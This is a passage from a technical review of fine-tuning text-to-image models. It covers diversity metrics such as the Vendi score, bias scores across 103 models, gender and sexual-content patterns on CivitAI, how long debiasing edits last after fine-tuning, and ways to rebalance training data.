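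$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

It ranges from 1, when all the pictures are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common.

Suppose an adapter makes 100 pictures of only two kinds, identical harbours and identical living rooms, and that a harbour and a room have a similarity of 0. The matrix then contains two blocks of ones. A block for $m$ pictures has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $m$, and dividing by 100 turns this into the group's share. (*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves a more general link between eigenvalues and how common each item is.)

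| Harbours and rooms | Entropy | Vendi score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.693 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 | 1.38 | 0.18 |

The model can draw two things in both cases, but the score falls when one of them becomes rare.

Two sets of 40 pictures can have the same average distance of 0.51 but different Vendi scores. If one set contains 20 identical pictures of a harbour and 20 identical pictures of a room, its Vendi score is 2.0. If every pair of pictures in the other set differs moderately, with a distance of 0.51, its score is 12.5.

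A comparison of the two models needs the same number of pictures, $n$, from each, because the maximum score depends on $n$. The choice of pictures also matters, because a score for pictures pooled from several prompts mixes variety within prompts with variety across them.

The result also depends on which network supplies the similarities. Yeh and colleagues compared four networks on collections sorted by artistic style or by subject. VGG-19, an older network, was the most sensitive to style when they measured variety by distances. It lost that advantage when they used the Vendi score, and they couldn't explain why.

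### The LyCORIS comparison

Yeh and colleagues developed LyCORIS, a library of fine-tuning methods, and used it to measure variety separately from how well the base model's style was preserved. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,706 images of anime characters, film characters, scenes, stuffed toys and styles, including Japanese woodblock prints and works by Félix Vallotton. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and two related methods, LoHa and LoKr, which build the correction from small matrices in different ways.

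They also varied the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), the layers trained and the size of the adapter, which made 26 configurations. They trained each one three times and saved the model after 10, 30 and 50 passes through the images. Each of the 234 saved models generated 14,900 pictures.

They used the Vendi score to measure variety within a prompt. To test preservation, they asked for each learned character, scene or toy as a pencil drawing, a watercolour, pixel art, a Van Gogh and a Monet. They then compared each picture with the base model's version from the same prompt and starting noise, using a measure called style loss:

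$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert G_i(x) - G_i(x') \rVert^2$$

The matrix $G_i$ records which features in one layer of VGG-19 tend to occur together, such as short strokes and orange patches, but not where they appear in the picture. A low loss means that the texture and colours have hardly changed.

Longer training generally made the pictures more faithful to the training images but reduced variety, prompt matching and preservation. Higher learning rates and larger adapters had much the same effect. Training only the attention layers considerably lowered fidelity but improved the other scores. The study's tentative ranking of the methods shows the same trade-off (5 is best).

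| Method | Fidelity to the training images | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 5 | 1 |
| LoKr | 4 | 2 |
| LoRA | 3 | 3 |
| LoHa | 2 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 1 | 5 |

The ranking for variety is exactly the reverse of the ranking for fidelity. Full fine-tuning ranks both first and last, depending only on the learning rate, so how strongly the model is fitted to the training images seems to matter more than the fine-tuning method.

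The fine-tuning methods didn't rank consistently on how well they preserved the base model's styles. Full fine-tuning preserved them best for one film character, while LoRA did for canals and waterfalls. Preservation was also only weakly correlated with variety, so a model can produce varied pictures and still have lost some of the base model's styles, such as watercolour.

More training didn't always make results worse. In all three runs, one large LoHa adapter barely responded to prompts after 10 passes, but after 50 it followed them much better and preserved styles better. Soboleva and colleagues saw a related problem in ordinary LoRA training on a toy duck, where some early pictures had the wrong background before the model had properly learned the duck. It is therefore worth testing several saved versions instead of assuming that the earliest is the most flexible.

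Yeh and colleagues measured preservation for characters, scenes and toys but not for the styles the models learned, which is an important gap for someone training a style adapter. They also proposed testing for leakage with prompts that omit the trigger word, but left these prompts out of the experiments. Because they converted all scores to ranks, the results show which settings lost more variety but not how much.

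### Newer models

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six adapter methods on FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a much newer model. They measured likeness to the trained object and "drift", or how far the pictures from general prompts moved away from the base model's. The table shows averages over 28 objects for LoRA and for OFT, which rotates the original weights instead of adding to them. All four rows use the same learning rate.

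| Adapter | Likeness to the object | Drift on general prompts | Prompt match on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 73.0 | 12.1 | 25.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 72.8 | 16.1 | 24.6 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 73.4 | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| OFT, block size 128 | 73.4 | 43.6 | 12.2 |

All four learned the objects about equally well, but the last did far more damage to everything else. Pictures of the trained object alone would not show this damage.

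Training error can also fail to reveal a loss of stylistic diversity. At the largest size tested, OFT had a slightly lower error than LoRA on ordinary photographs, even though its pictures had drifted nearly three times as far from the base model's. But Li and colleagues trained on objects, not styles, and measured change from the base model rather than variety, so a model with high drift could in principle still produce varied pictures.

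Laria and colleagues found that DreamBooth shifted the output for unrelated prompts by a similar amount in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and Sana. They also measured colour, which is closer to style. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of 18 everyday subjects and for an empty prompt, then calculated the distance between the colour distributions of the base and tuned models. The distance averaged 0.56, compared with 0.11 between two batches from the base model. The background colour of the training photographs affected the colours of unrelated subjects. A painter's palette could plausibly spread in the same way, although these models had learned objects, people and scenes.

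*Only-Style* (2025) tested LoRA adapters for SDXL that had each learned a style from a single reference image. The adapters copied a significant amount of that image's content into new pictures, according to every measure of leakage. Kang and colleagues found that optimising Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the LAION aesthetic score with two reward-training methods, ReFL and DRaFT, sharply reduced the variety of its images and how well they matched their prompts.

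### When the scores mislead

Broken pictures can raise a diversity score. Suppose 40 pictures all show the same lamplit room, which gives a Vendi score of 1. If three of them are instead broken in three different ways, the score rises to 1.42. A model that draws a second subject in four of its 40 pictures scores only 1.38. The tester should therefore remove broken pictures and those that ignore the prompt before calculating the score, and report how many were removed for each model.

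A model that learns its subject poorly can also produce more varied images. Yeh and colleagues found more variety when the captions contained no descriptive tags, mostly because the model had also linked the trigger word to clutter in the training images. Variety also rose when the captions kept every automatic tag, because the trigger word then covered only part of the subject. One such model associated a sculpture with the tag "Christmas tree" and drew only the background when given the trigger word.

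Fidelity scores are misleading in the opposite way. A common one is the average cosine similarity $S$ between generated and training images. Yeh and colleagues show that

$$1 - S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \bar z_1 - \bar z_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2\right)$$

where $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_2$ are the centres of the two sets and $\text{Var}_1$ and $\text{Var}_2$ measure their spread. Suppose the squared distance between the centres is 0.1 and both sets have a spread of 0.4, so $S$ is 0.55. If the adapter's spread falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, $S$ rises to 0.70. The adapter appears to have learned the style better when it has only become more repetitive. The distance between the centres avoids this problem.

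A narrow range can also be what the user wants. An adapter for one painter should keep the brushwork constant, but it should not also repeat the same poses, rooms and layouts. *T-DIG* (2026) measures similarity in one named aspect, such as "lighting" or "pose". For the harbour adapter, this could show whether poses have become more alike without penalising the constant brushwork.

The painter's work is another useful baseline. The maker can generate one picture from each of the 40 training captions and compare the Vendi score of these pictures with that of the 40 paintings. If the paintings score 12 and the generated pictures score 5, the adapter's output is less varied than the artist's work.

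People should also check the result. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) points out that most earlier studies never tested their diversity measures against human judgment. A simple check is to show people an unlabelled grid of images from each model and ask which grid varies more in a particular attribute, such as layout.

### One narrow model and many users

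The pictures people share can be diverse as a group even if each person uses a narrow adapter. Suppose ten users each train an adapter that produces a single look, completely different from the other nine. Each user's pictures have a Vendi score of 1, but all their pictures together score 10. If everyone then switches to one popular adapter that produces the same five looks equally often, each user's score rises to 5 while the combined score falls to 5. The model comparisons above test one model at a time, so they can't show which of these is happening.

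Fine-tuning could even increase variety overall. If general-purpose models have converged on a few default looks, as Lee argues, users who never fine-tune will all get similar pictures, and a narrow adapter trained on an obscure painter's work adds something new.

The number of available adapters doesn't measure stylistic diversity either, because some are much more popular than others. If one adapter produces half of all pictures and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the effective number of styles is only about 63, even if all 1,001 adapters have completely different styles.

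To find out whether popular artists' styles crowd out others, researchers would need dated samples of the pictures people publish, with the number and share of pictures in each style. Shares alone could mislead, because if a famous painter's adapter attracts new users who would otherwise have made no pictures, every other style's share falls even if nobody stops using those styles. Following the same users over time would show whether they had given up other styles.

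## What studies of fine-tuned models have found

Few researchers have counted the women and men in a model's images before and after fine-tuning. Most of the published evidence addresses related questions, such as how often fine-tuned models generate content that users didn't request, or what people post after using these models.

### A bias score for 103 models

In the largest comparison, *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) scored 103 models for bias, all published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between August 2022 and December 2024. They concluded that art and style-transfer models are significantly biased, while general-purpose models are becoming less biased.

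The study didn't measure gender, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning on art increases gender skew. Its prompts named 100 randomly chosen objects, and each model drew 300 pictures, three of each object. In this study, "bias" means a tendency to add things to a picture, leave things out or keep repeating the same content.

To measure this, the study used a captioning model to describe each picture and software to compare the objects in the caption with those in the prompt. This comparison produced two of the study's three metrics.

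Distribution bias, $B_D$, measures how evenly the unrequested objects are spread. The software counts each one across all the captions, sorts them from most to least common, rescales the counts to run from 1 to 0, and calculates the area under the resulting curve:

$$B_D = \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} \frac{\tilde n_i + \tilde n_{i+1}}{2}$$

Here $\tilde n_i$ is the rescaled count of object $i$, and $M$ is the number of different objects. If five unrequested objects appear 11, 9, 7, 3 and 1 times, the area is 2.1. If one object dominates, with counts of 41, 3, 2, 2 and 1, the area falls to 0.6. A higher distribution bias therefore means a less biased model, despite the metric's name.

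Jaccard hallucination, $H_J$, measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt, $X$, and those in the caption, $Y$. For one picture it is

$$H_J = 1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

and the model's score is the average over all its pictures. If the prompt asks for an apple and the model draws an apple on a tree, one of the two objects matches, so the score is 0.5. A tree without apples scores 1. Since a single extra object is enough for a score of 0.5, it isn't surprising that the average over all 103 models was about 0.55.

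The third metric, the generative miss rate ($M_G$), is the share of pictures in which a separate classifier doesn't recognise the requested object.

The combined score is

$$B_{\log} = -\left[\ln B_D + \ln(1 - H_J) + \ln(1 - M_G)\right]$$

and a higher value means more bias. Most models score below zero, so −1.2 is more biased than −1.6. The table shows the averages for each category.

| Category | Distribution bias (lower is more biased) | Hallucination | Miss rate | Combined score |
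|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (general-purpose) | 10.8 | 0.518 | 0.002 | −1.596 |
| Photo realism | 11.1 | 0.539 | 0.000 | −1.595 |
| Art | 10.0 | 0.616 | 0.054 | −1.158 |
| Animation and anime | 10.4 | 0.597 | 0.083 | −1.150 |

Art models and foundation models have nearly the same average distribution score, 10.0 and 10.8. Based on these averages, hallucination accounts for about two thirds of the gap between them.

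The metrics do detect what they were designed to detect. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) introduced them in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* and tested them on models they had deliberately corrupted, for example to draw McDonald's products when a prompt mentioned a burger. They also used prompts about people of unstated gender, such as "a person wearing a watch". The captions for Stable Diffusion's pictures contained "man" 1,326 times and "woman" 940 times. For another model, Kandinsky, the counts were 2,033 and 536. The same software could therefore have given a rough gender count for all 103 models if the prompts had included people.

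### Why the art models scored higher

Much of the gap reflects what the makers of these models intended. The most biased model on the list, with a combined score of 3.37, generates character skins for the game Minecraft. Its captions almost never match the prompt, but its users presumably want Minecraft skins. Vice and colleagues describe the higher bias of such models as a by-product of designing them for specific tasks.

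The art average also depends heavily on two of the ten art models. One draws sprite sheets, which show a pixel-art game character from several angles, and the other is a version of Pony Diffusion. Without these two, the average falls from −1.158 to about −1.50, and the gap with foundation models shrinks by nearly four fifths. Even with them included, the gap of 0.44 has a margin of error of about 0.5, because there are few art models and their scores vary widely.

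Inkpunk-Diffusion, an art fine-tune, is the least biased of all 103 models, with a score of −2.17. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 scored −1.64 and −1.50, so a strong style does not have to raise the score. General-purpose models can also differ widely. Stable Diffusion 1.1 scored −1.17, and the gap between it and version 1.4 is slightly larger than the gap between art and foundation models.

The categories don't separate fine-tuned models from base models either. The art group includes Kandinsky 2.1 and Playground v2.5, both general models, while the base version of Stable Diffusion XL is listed under photo realism. The study doesn't systematically compare fine-tuned models with the models they came from, so it can't show how much fine-tuning changed the score.

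Vice and colleagues also report that bias in art and animation models rose steeply over the 28 months. Among the ten art models, the rise depends on the last one released, a version of Pony Diffusion. Without it, the scores fall slightly over time.

The hallucination metric is probably the most useful part of this study for someone training a style adapter, because it can detect style leakage. If the harbour adapter adds a window and a lamp to every picture of an apple, its hallucination score will rise. The metric would miss a change in brushwork, because a caption that lists objects contains little information about how they were painted.

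### What people make and post on CivitAI

Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models from CivitAI, covering November 2022 to December 2024. In a sample of about one image in a thousand, they found 6.24 women for every man.

That figure is the plain average of 24 monthly ratios, so January 2023, with 48 people in the sample, counts as much as December 2024, with 3,564. Pooling everyone gives about 6 women per man, or roughly 86% women. The ratio shows no upward trend, at 6.3 in May 2023 and 5.8 in December 2024. Sexual content did increase, with the share of images rated above the all-ages level rising from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Over the same period, the number of images posted per month grew from about 27,000 to 5.5 million. The women in the images were also younger than the men, with an average estimated age of 24 against 31.

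Base models tend to skew toward men when prompts leave gender open, the opposite of the skew in fine-tuned models. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, and 76.4% of the pictures showed men. Even in occupations that women have historically dominated, 57.6% showed men.

The occupation prompts left the person's gender to the model, while the CivitAI ratio also reflects what users asked for and chose to post. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning turned a male majority into a large female one.

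The data could help separate these explanations, because many image records include the prompt and the models used. A researcher could select images whose prompts mention a person but no gender, then compare those from a base model to those from a popular fine-tune. The result would still depend on which images people chose to post. Wagner and Cetinic leave a closer study of prompts to future work.

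Their test of ten popular checkpoints comes closer to measuring defaults because they wrote the prompts themselves. They also ran "woman" and "man" through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, from which most of the ten descend, and judged the base models noticeably biased and the popular derivatives more so. This is some evidence that the derivatives sexualise women more than their base models do.

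This evidence is illustrative, though, because Wagner and Cetinic show the pictures from a single random seed and give no rates, so readers can't tell how often each checkpoint generates a nude woman. Both prompts specify a gender, so the test covers how the models portray women and men but not which gender they generate by default. The checkpoints were also the ten most downloaded. If users prefer models that make nudes, those models will reach the top of the list even if most fine-tuned checkpoints are no more sexualised than their base models.

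The tags makers give their models suggest that this demand exists. About 29% of all models on the site are tagged "woman", and 21% of those are also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of the models tagged "man". Wagner and Cetinic were surprised to find "female" among the tags of adapters that only change style, including a collection of Pony Diffusion styles downloaded more than 520,000 times. The makers may have trained these adapters on pictures of women, or they may just have expected the tag to attract attention. Because tags are advertising, they are weak evidence about a model's training images.

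### Captions from an anime image board

The study has stronger evidence about training captions, because many adapter files still contain them. Writing captions by hand is slow, so most makers use software. Wagner and Cetinic looked for captions in the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the captioning system for about 11,000.

About 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, which writes full sentences and has a vocabulary of artists, mediums and art movements. More than 70% matched taggers trained on Danbooru, an anime image board whose users label pictures with short tags. These taggers predict the tags for new images. Their output looks like "1girl, red dress, white background". Popular LoRA training tools include such taggers, so a maker can tag a whole folder at once.

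Danbooru's vocabulary reflects its community, with many explicit sexual terms and comparatively few for nature or art history. About half of the models with extractable captions contained at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category. The taggers are also common outside anime, since 42.6% of the adapters that imitate a real person included tags from Danbooru.

For example, the maker of one adapter for a female character trained it on 108 images. The tagger added "1girl" to all of them, "bare shoulders" to 84, "breasts" to 62 and "weapon" to 53.

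Danbooru tags nearly always state a figure's gender, which should help keep the model from associating that gender with the trigger word. The tags may therefore protect neutral prompts from gender skew better than a caption like "a figure by a window", which doesn't mention gender.

The tags could still make the portrayal of women worse if the model comes to associate "1girl" with bare shoulders. The tagger will also leave out whatever Danbooru has few words for, such as the type of landscape or the period of a costume, and the model could learn to associate those features with the trigger word. Wagner and Cetinic catalogued the captions but didn't train adapters to test their effects, so all of this is inference.

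If the maker of the harbour adapter used a Danbooru tagger, the most important thing to check would be how it labels the men. A tagger trained on anime might miss an old fisherman or label him a girl, and the model would then learn something quite different from his picture than the maker intended.

### Gender before and after style training

The most direct evidence on gender comes from *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared its pictures of six professions before and after. Three of the four fine-tuning methods used 1,220 pictures in the style of the anime series Naruto, with automatic captions. The fourth, DreamBooth, used photographs of objects and pets. CLIP labelled the people in the generated pictures as women or men.

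The study mainly examines a model that researchers had already edited to reduce its bias, but it also covers the usual case, fine-tuning the unedited model. The table shows the gender scores for the unedited model.

| Profession | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
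| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the average gender bias. Full fine-tuning and LoRA left it at 0.77, DoRA lowered it to 0.71, and DreamBooth raised it to 0.78. A model trained on more than a thousand anime pictures was on average about as skewed as before, even though its style had visibly changed.

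This result is evidence against the idea that style training always amplifies gender skew, but it has limits. Three of the six professions started at 0.88 or above on a scale that ends at 1, so they had little room to get worse. The study doesn't report how many women and men the Naruto pictures show, and a set with 90% women might have had a much larger effect. The training is also described inconsistently. According to the main text, LoRA and DoRA changed only the text encoder, but according to the appendix, both left it frozen.

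It is also unclear what the scores are. The text defines them as deviations from an even split:

$$\delta = \left|\frac{F - 50}{50}\right|$$

where $F$ is the percentage of women, so 0 means parity and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. But after the debiasing edit, all six professions scored between 0.50 and 0.63. As deviations, these would mean that the edited model still drew about three people of one gender for every one of the other. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced the editing method, reports much better results. For example, the deviation for teachers fell from 0.42 to 0.06. The edited scores therefore look more like plain shares, with 0.5 as parity.

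The scores for the unedited model suggest the opposite. Two other studies, *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) and *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024), counted women in pictures of the same professions from the same version of Stable Diffusion. The table converts their counts into both kinds of score.

| Profession | Score in the disputed table | Expected if it is the majority gender's share | Expected if it is a deviation |
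|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.61–0.70 |
| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.44–0.54 |

The figures for teachers and lawyers clearly make more sense as deviations, while those for hairdressers make more sense as shares. The table may mix the two. The unedited model's average is flat on either reading, but the edited model's results depend on which reading is correct.

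### How long debiasing edits last

A debiasing edit changes a few of a model's weights directly, without training on new pictures. The method in this study adjusts the attention layers that connect the prompt to the picture, so that "a CEO" produces a man less often. If adding a style weakens the edit, a developer could release a balanced model and users could unknowingly make it biased again.

The paper concludes that every fine-tuning method weakened the correction for every profession, but its numbers don't fully support this. It measures change as an absolute difference, so a move toward parity counts the same as a move away from it. DoRA, for example, took hairdressers from 0.63 to 0.43. If these are shares, the profession went from 13 points off parity to 7, but the paper counts the 0.20 change as one of the largest losses.

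| Average over six professions | Edited model | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as published | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Distance from parity, if the scores are shares | 5 points | 13 points | 14 points | 10 points | 10 points |

If the scores are shares, fine-tuning weakened the edits. The unedited model was 29 points from parity on average, so roughly 60 to 80% of the correction remained. LoRA's average of 0.49 is close to parity only because large errors cancel out, with teachers at 0.24 and hairdressers at 0.78. If the scores are deviations, LoRA made the edited model slightly more balanced and DoRA left it unchanged on average.

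Sampling error is the other problem. The paper reports generating 30 pictures per profession with each model. With samples of that size, a change has a margin of error of about 25 points when the gender split is near even. Only one of the 24 changes exceeds that margin (teachers after LoRA, at 29 points), and chance alone would produce about one. Chance would also produce an average change of about 10 points, close to the 11.5 that the paper reports for full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA.

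But the true number of pictures may be larger. A score of 0.98 can't come from 30 pictures, since 29 out of 30 is 0.97, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If each profession had 150 pictures, the margin would be about 11 points, and nine of the 24 changes would exceed it.

DreamBooth changed the edited model least, by 5.7 points on average. According to the appendix, the researchers' version of DreamBooth froze all the weights and learned only a new word, which is textual inversion. In that case, the images generated for "a CEO" shouldn't have changed at all, and the 5.7 points would be noise. The advice to prefer DreamBooth for preserving an edit would then not apply to standard DreamBooth.

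The study's evidence on edits meant to reduce unsafe content is somewhat stronger, because human annotators judged the pictures. The pictures came from 50 prompts that tend to produce violence, nudity or similar content. Stable Diffusion's safety filter blacked out some of them.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
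| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The edited model produced 2 unsafe pictures before LoRA training and 11 after it, about as many as before the edit. That rise is larger than chance would usually produce. Full fine-tuning and DoRA increased the number of safe pictures as well as unsafe ones, because the filter stopped blacking out pictures. The filter may recognise nudity less reliably in anime. With FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, the edit cut unsafe pictures from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised them to 7.

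The researchers also followed one prompt, for a man without clothes, through DoRA training on the Naruto pictures. At first, the edited model drew him clothed. By step 800 he was topless, and the Naruto style became clearly visible at about the same time. This is a single example, but it suggests that stopping training early enough to keep the edit might also mean stopping before the model has learned the style.

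Gender edits may be fragile because their effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. TIME, the method in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, needs a separate edit strength for each profession, which its developers tuned until one test prompt gave about 50% women. With other wordings, the share of women among teachers went from 85% before the edit to 35% after it, and among lawyers from 29% to 62%. Edits also affected other professions, so making the model draw more women as software developers made it draw more women as CEOs. A correction this sensitive to wording could easily become too strong or too weak once fine-tuning changes the weights around it.

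Where an edit is stored might also affect how well it lasts. The method in *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* changes only one word's vector, which is 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It raised the share of women in generated images of CEOs from 6% to 40%. An adapter that doesn't change word vectors can't overwrite this edit, but it can still change how the rest of the model responds to it. The durability study didn't include this method.

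Anyone who fine-tunes a debiased model should measure its gender skew again afterwards and be prepared to repeat the edit, because even the most favourable reading of the disputed scores leaves large changes in individual professions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the training images to measure the effect on the gender split in generated images. No published experiment appears to have trained adapters on one artist's work while changing only the proportion of women in the tuning set. Such an experiment would most directly test whether a tuning set with 90% women produces more images of female engineers than a set with 50%.

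The closest fine-tuning experiment, *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), varied skin tone. It fine-tuned models on synthetic pictures of people, including a set of about 35,600 balanced across light, medium and dark skin, and found that the set's composition greatly affected the fairness of the resulting model. The researchers also varied gender, clothing and job, but did so to keep the set diverse. The set was nearly a thousand times larger than most artists' tuning sets.

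Other experiments controlled the training data but trained models from scratch. Roos and colleagues did this to test generation settings, not the effect of the mix of faces. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) trained diffusion models on balanced sets of faces. The generated faces were less balanced than the training data, and how much less depended on the dataset and its size. Models trained on small sets also copied individual training images without reproducing the overall mix. An adapter that memorises some of its 40 paintings might therefore still not match their gender ratio.

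The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could choose a painter who made many portraits of both women and men, and build training sets of 20 portraits, with 5, 10 or 15 of women, all captioned the same way. Using five random sets for each proportion would show how much the results depend on which paintings are chosen. Training the 15 adapters would take 15 to 45 hours on a consumer graphics card at the usual speed, and each adapter could then generate 500 images of engineers.

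The hard part would be changing the sitters' gender without changing anything else. In a set like the harbour painter's, replacing ten women with ten men would also change the palette and the background. The researcher would need to match the portraits on colour, pose and setting, which wouldn't be possible with many painters' work.

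## Reducing bias through the training data

Several groups have trained models on balanced sets of images to correct a base model's skew. Adapter makers can use the same methods, though the resources they require vary widely.

| Option | What it needs | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove images | Other works by the artist, or a set large enough to cut | The mix of people in the set | The set shrinks, or its colours change along with the people |
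| Give some images more weight | A gender label for each image | How often training uses each image | The adapter memorises the few images with high weights |
| Rewrite the captions | Some hours of editing | Which words the model links to gender | Neutral prompts keep the base model's skew |
| Add synthetic images | A model that can draw the missing people in the right style | The mix of people in the set | The style weakens |
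| Train toward a target split | A gender classifier and hundreds of GPU hours | The gender split in the output | The model learns to fool the classifier |

### Adding and removing images

Of the harbour painter's 40 pictures, 20 show only women and seven show only men. The best remedy is to add pictures of men from the painter's other works, because real paintings correct the imbalance without weakening the style. If the painter hardly ever painted men and there are no more to add, the maker could delete 13 of the pictures of women. That would leave seven pictures of each gender and 13 others, such as empty quays and groups.

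The set has shrunk from 40 pictures to 27. A training run of 1,000 steps uses each one 37 times instead of 25, so the adapter is more likely to memorise them. The colours also shift toward the grey of the harbour, because most of the deleted pictures were lamplit interiors.

Deleting pictures at random does little to change how the set portrays women, since most of the seven women left will still be sitting indoors. The maker should start by deleting pictures that repeat the same seated pose, and should keep the picture of the one woman who works at a trade.

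### Giving some images more weight

Reweighting keeps every picture but makes the rarer kind count for more. If the maker knows the gender in each picture, the weight for gender $g$ is

$$w_g = \frac{\text{target share of } g}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the set}}$$

Of the 27 single-gender pictures, 74% show women and 26% show men, so a 50/50 target gives weights of about 0.68 for pictures of women and 1.93 for pictures of men. Listing each picture of a man three times is a simple approximation.

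In a run of 1,000 steps, training would then use each of those seven pictures about 56 times and every other picture about 19 times. This balances the count, but the set still has only seven paintings of men, and the adapter may reproduce them.

Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, studied the harder case in which nobody has labelled the images. They trained image models from scratch on a large biased set and a small unbiased reference set. A classifier learned to tell the two sets apart, and each picture $x$ received the weight

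$$w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{1 - d(x)}$$

where $d(x)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the reference set. If the biased set is mostly women, its men tend to get higher weights because they look more typical of the reference set.

In practice, the classifier was too confident. In a test with 40,000 faces, 80% of them female, more than three quarters of the biased set received a weight below 0.01, so the model learned almost nothing from those pictures. The researchers therefore calculated the weights on noisy versions of the pictures, where the two sets are harder to tell apart, and added a matching correction to what the network learns. The table shows FID, a measure of how far the generated faces are from a large balanced collection in quality and variety (lower is better).

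| Training data | FID with 500 reference faces | FID with 5,000 reference faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 12.69 | 6.22 |
| Both sets, no weights | 7.29 | 4.88 |
| Both sets, plain weights | 11.30 | 5.50 |
| Both sets, weights that depend on the noise | 7.10 | 4.49 |

Training only on the small balanced set gave the worst FID, and plain weights did worse than no weights. But FID doesn't measure gender balance separately. In a test on CelebA, the share of women in the output was 55.8% without weights, 51.7% with plain weights and 51.1% with the new ones, so both kinds corrected most of the skew. An adapter starts from a model that can already draw faces, so training it only on a small balanced set may hurt results less than it did here.

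### Captions in a balanced set

Even a balanced set can have skewed captions. The harbour captions mention gender for five of the seven pictures of men but only six of the 20 pictures of women. If the maker balances the set by deleting 13 pictures of women at random, about five of the seven remaining pictures of women will have gender-neutral captions, compared with two of the seven pictures of men. About 70% of the neutral captions will still describe women.

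*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* includes a large test of how captions affect gender in generated images. Researchers at the AI company Runway wrote roughly 89,000 prompts that combined 170 professions and 57 ethnicities with different genders, ages, clothes and places. They used GPT-3.5 to add detail to the prompts and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate the images. The prompts were split about equally between women and men, with only 596 for non-binary people.

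They then fine-tuned two models on these pictures, once with ethnicity and gender in the captions and once without. Each model generated ten pictures for each of 340 neutral prompts.

| Share of women | Before fine-tuning | Captions state gender | Captions omit gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31% | 47% | 61% |
| SDXL | 32% | 31% | 38% |

The SDXL results are what one would expect if captions that state gender lead the model to tie it to words like "woman". Images from neutral prompts kept the base model's gender split when the captions stated gender, and moved slightly toward the training set's balance when they didn't. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits this explanation less well. Its balance improved even when the captions stated gender, and it overshot to 61% when they didn't, although the training pictures were evenly split. The paper doesn't explain the difference between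 the two models.

This suggests that the right captions depend on the goal. If a training set is skewed, stating gender in the captions helps keep the skew from affecting images generated from gender-neutral prompts. Omitting gender is probably better when the maker has balanced the set to correct the base model, because the balance then has more effect on those images.

The paper's headline gain of 97.7% for gender is the rise in the ratio of women to men in Stable Diffusion 1.5's output from 0.45 to 0.89. The researchers count a ratio of 0.8 or more as fair, so the version whose output is 61% women passes with a ratio of 1.57, even though its ratio of men to women is only 0.64. The best SDXL version fails, with a ratio of 0.61.

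### What synthetic images bring with them

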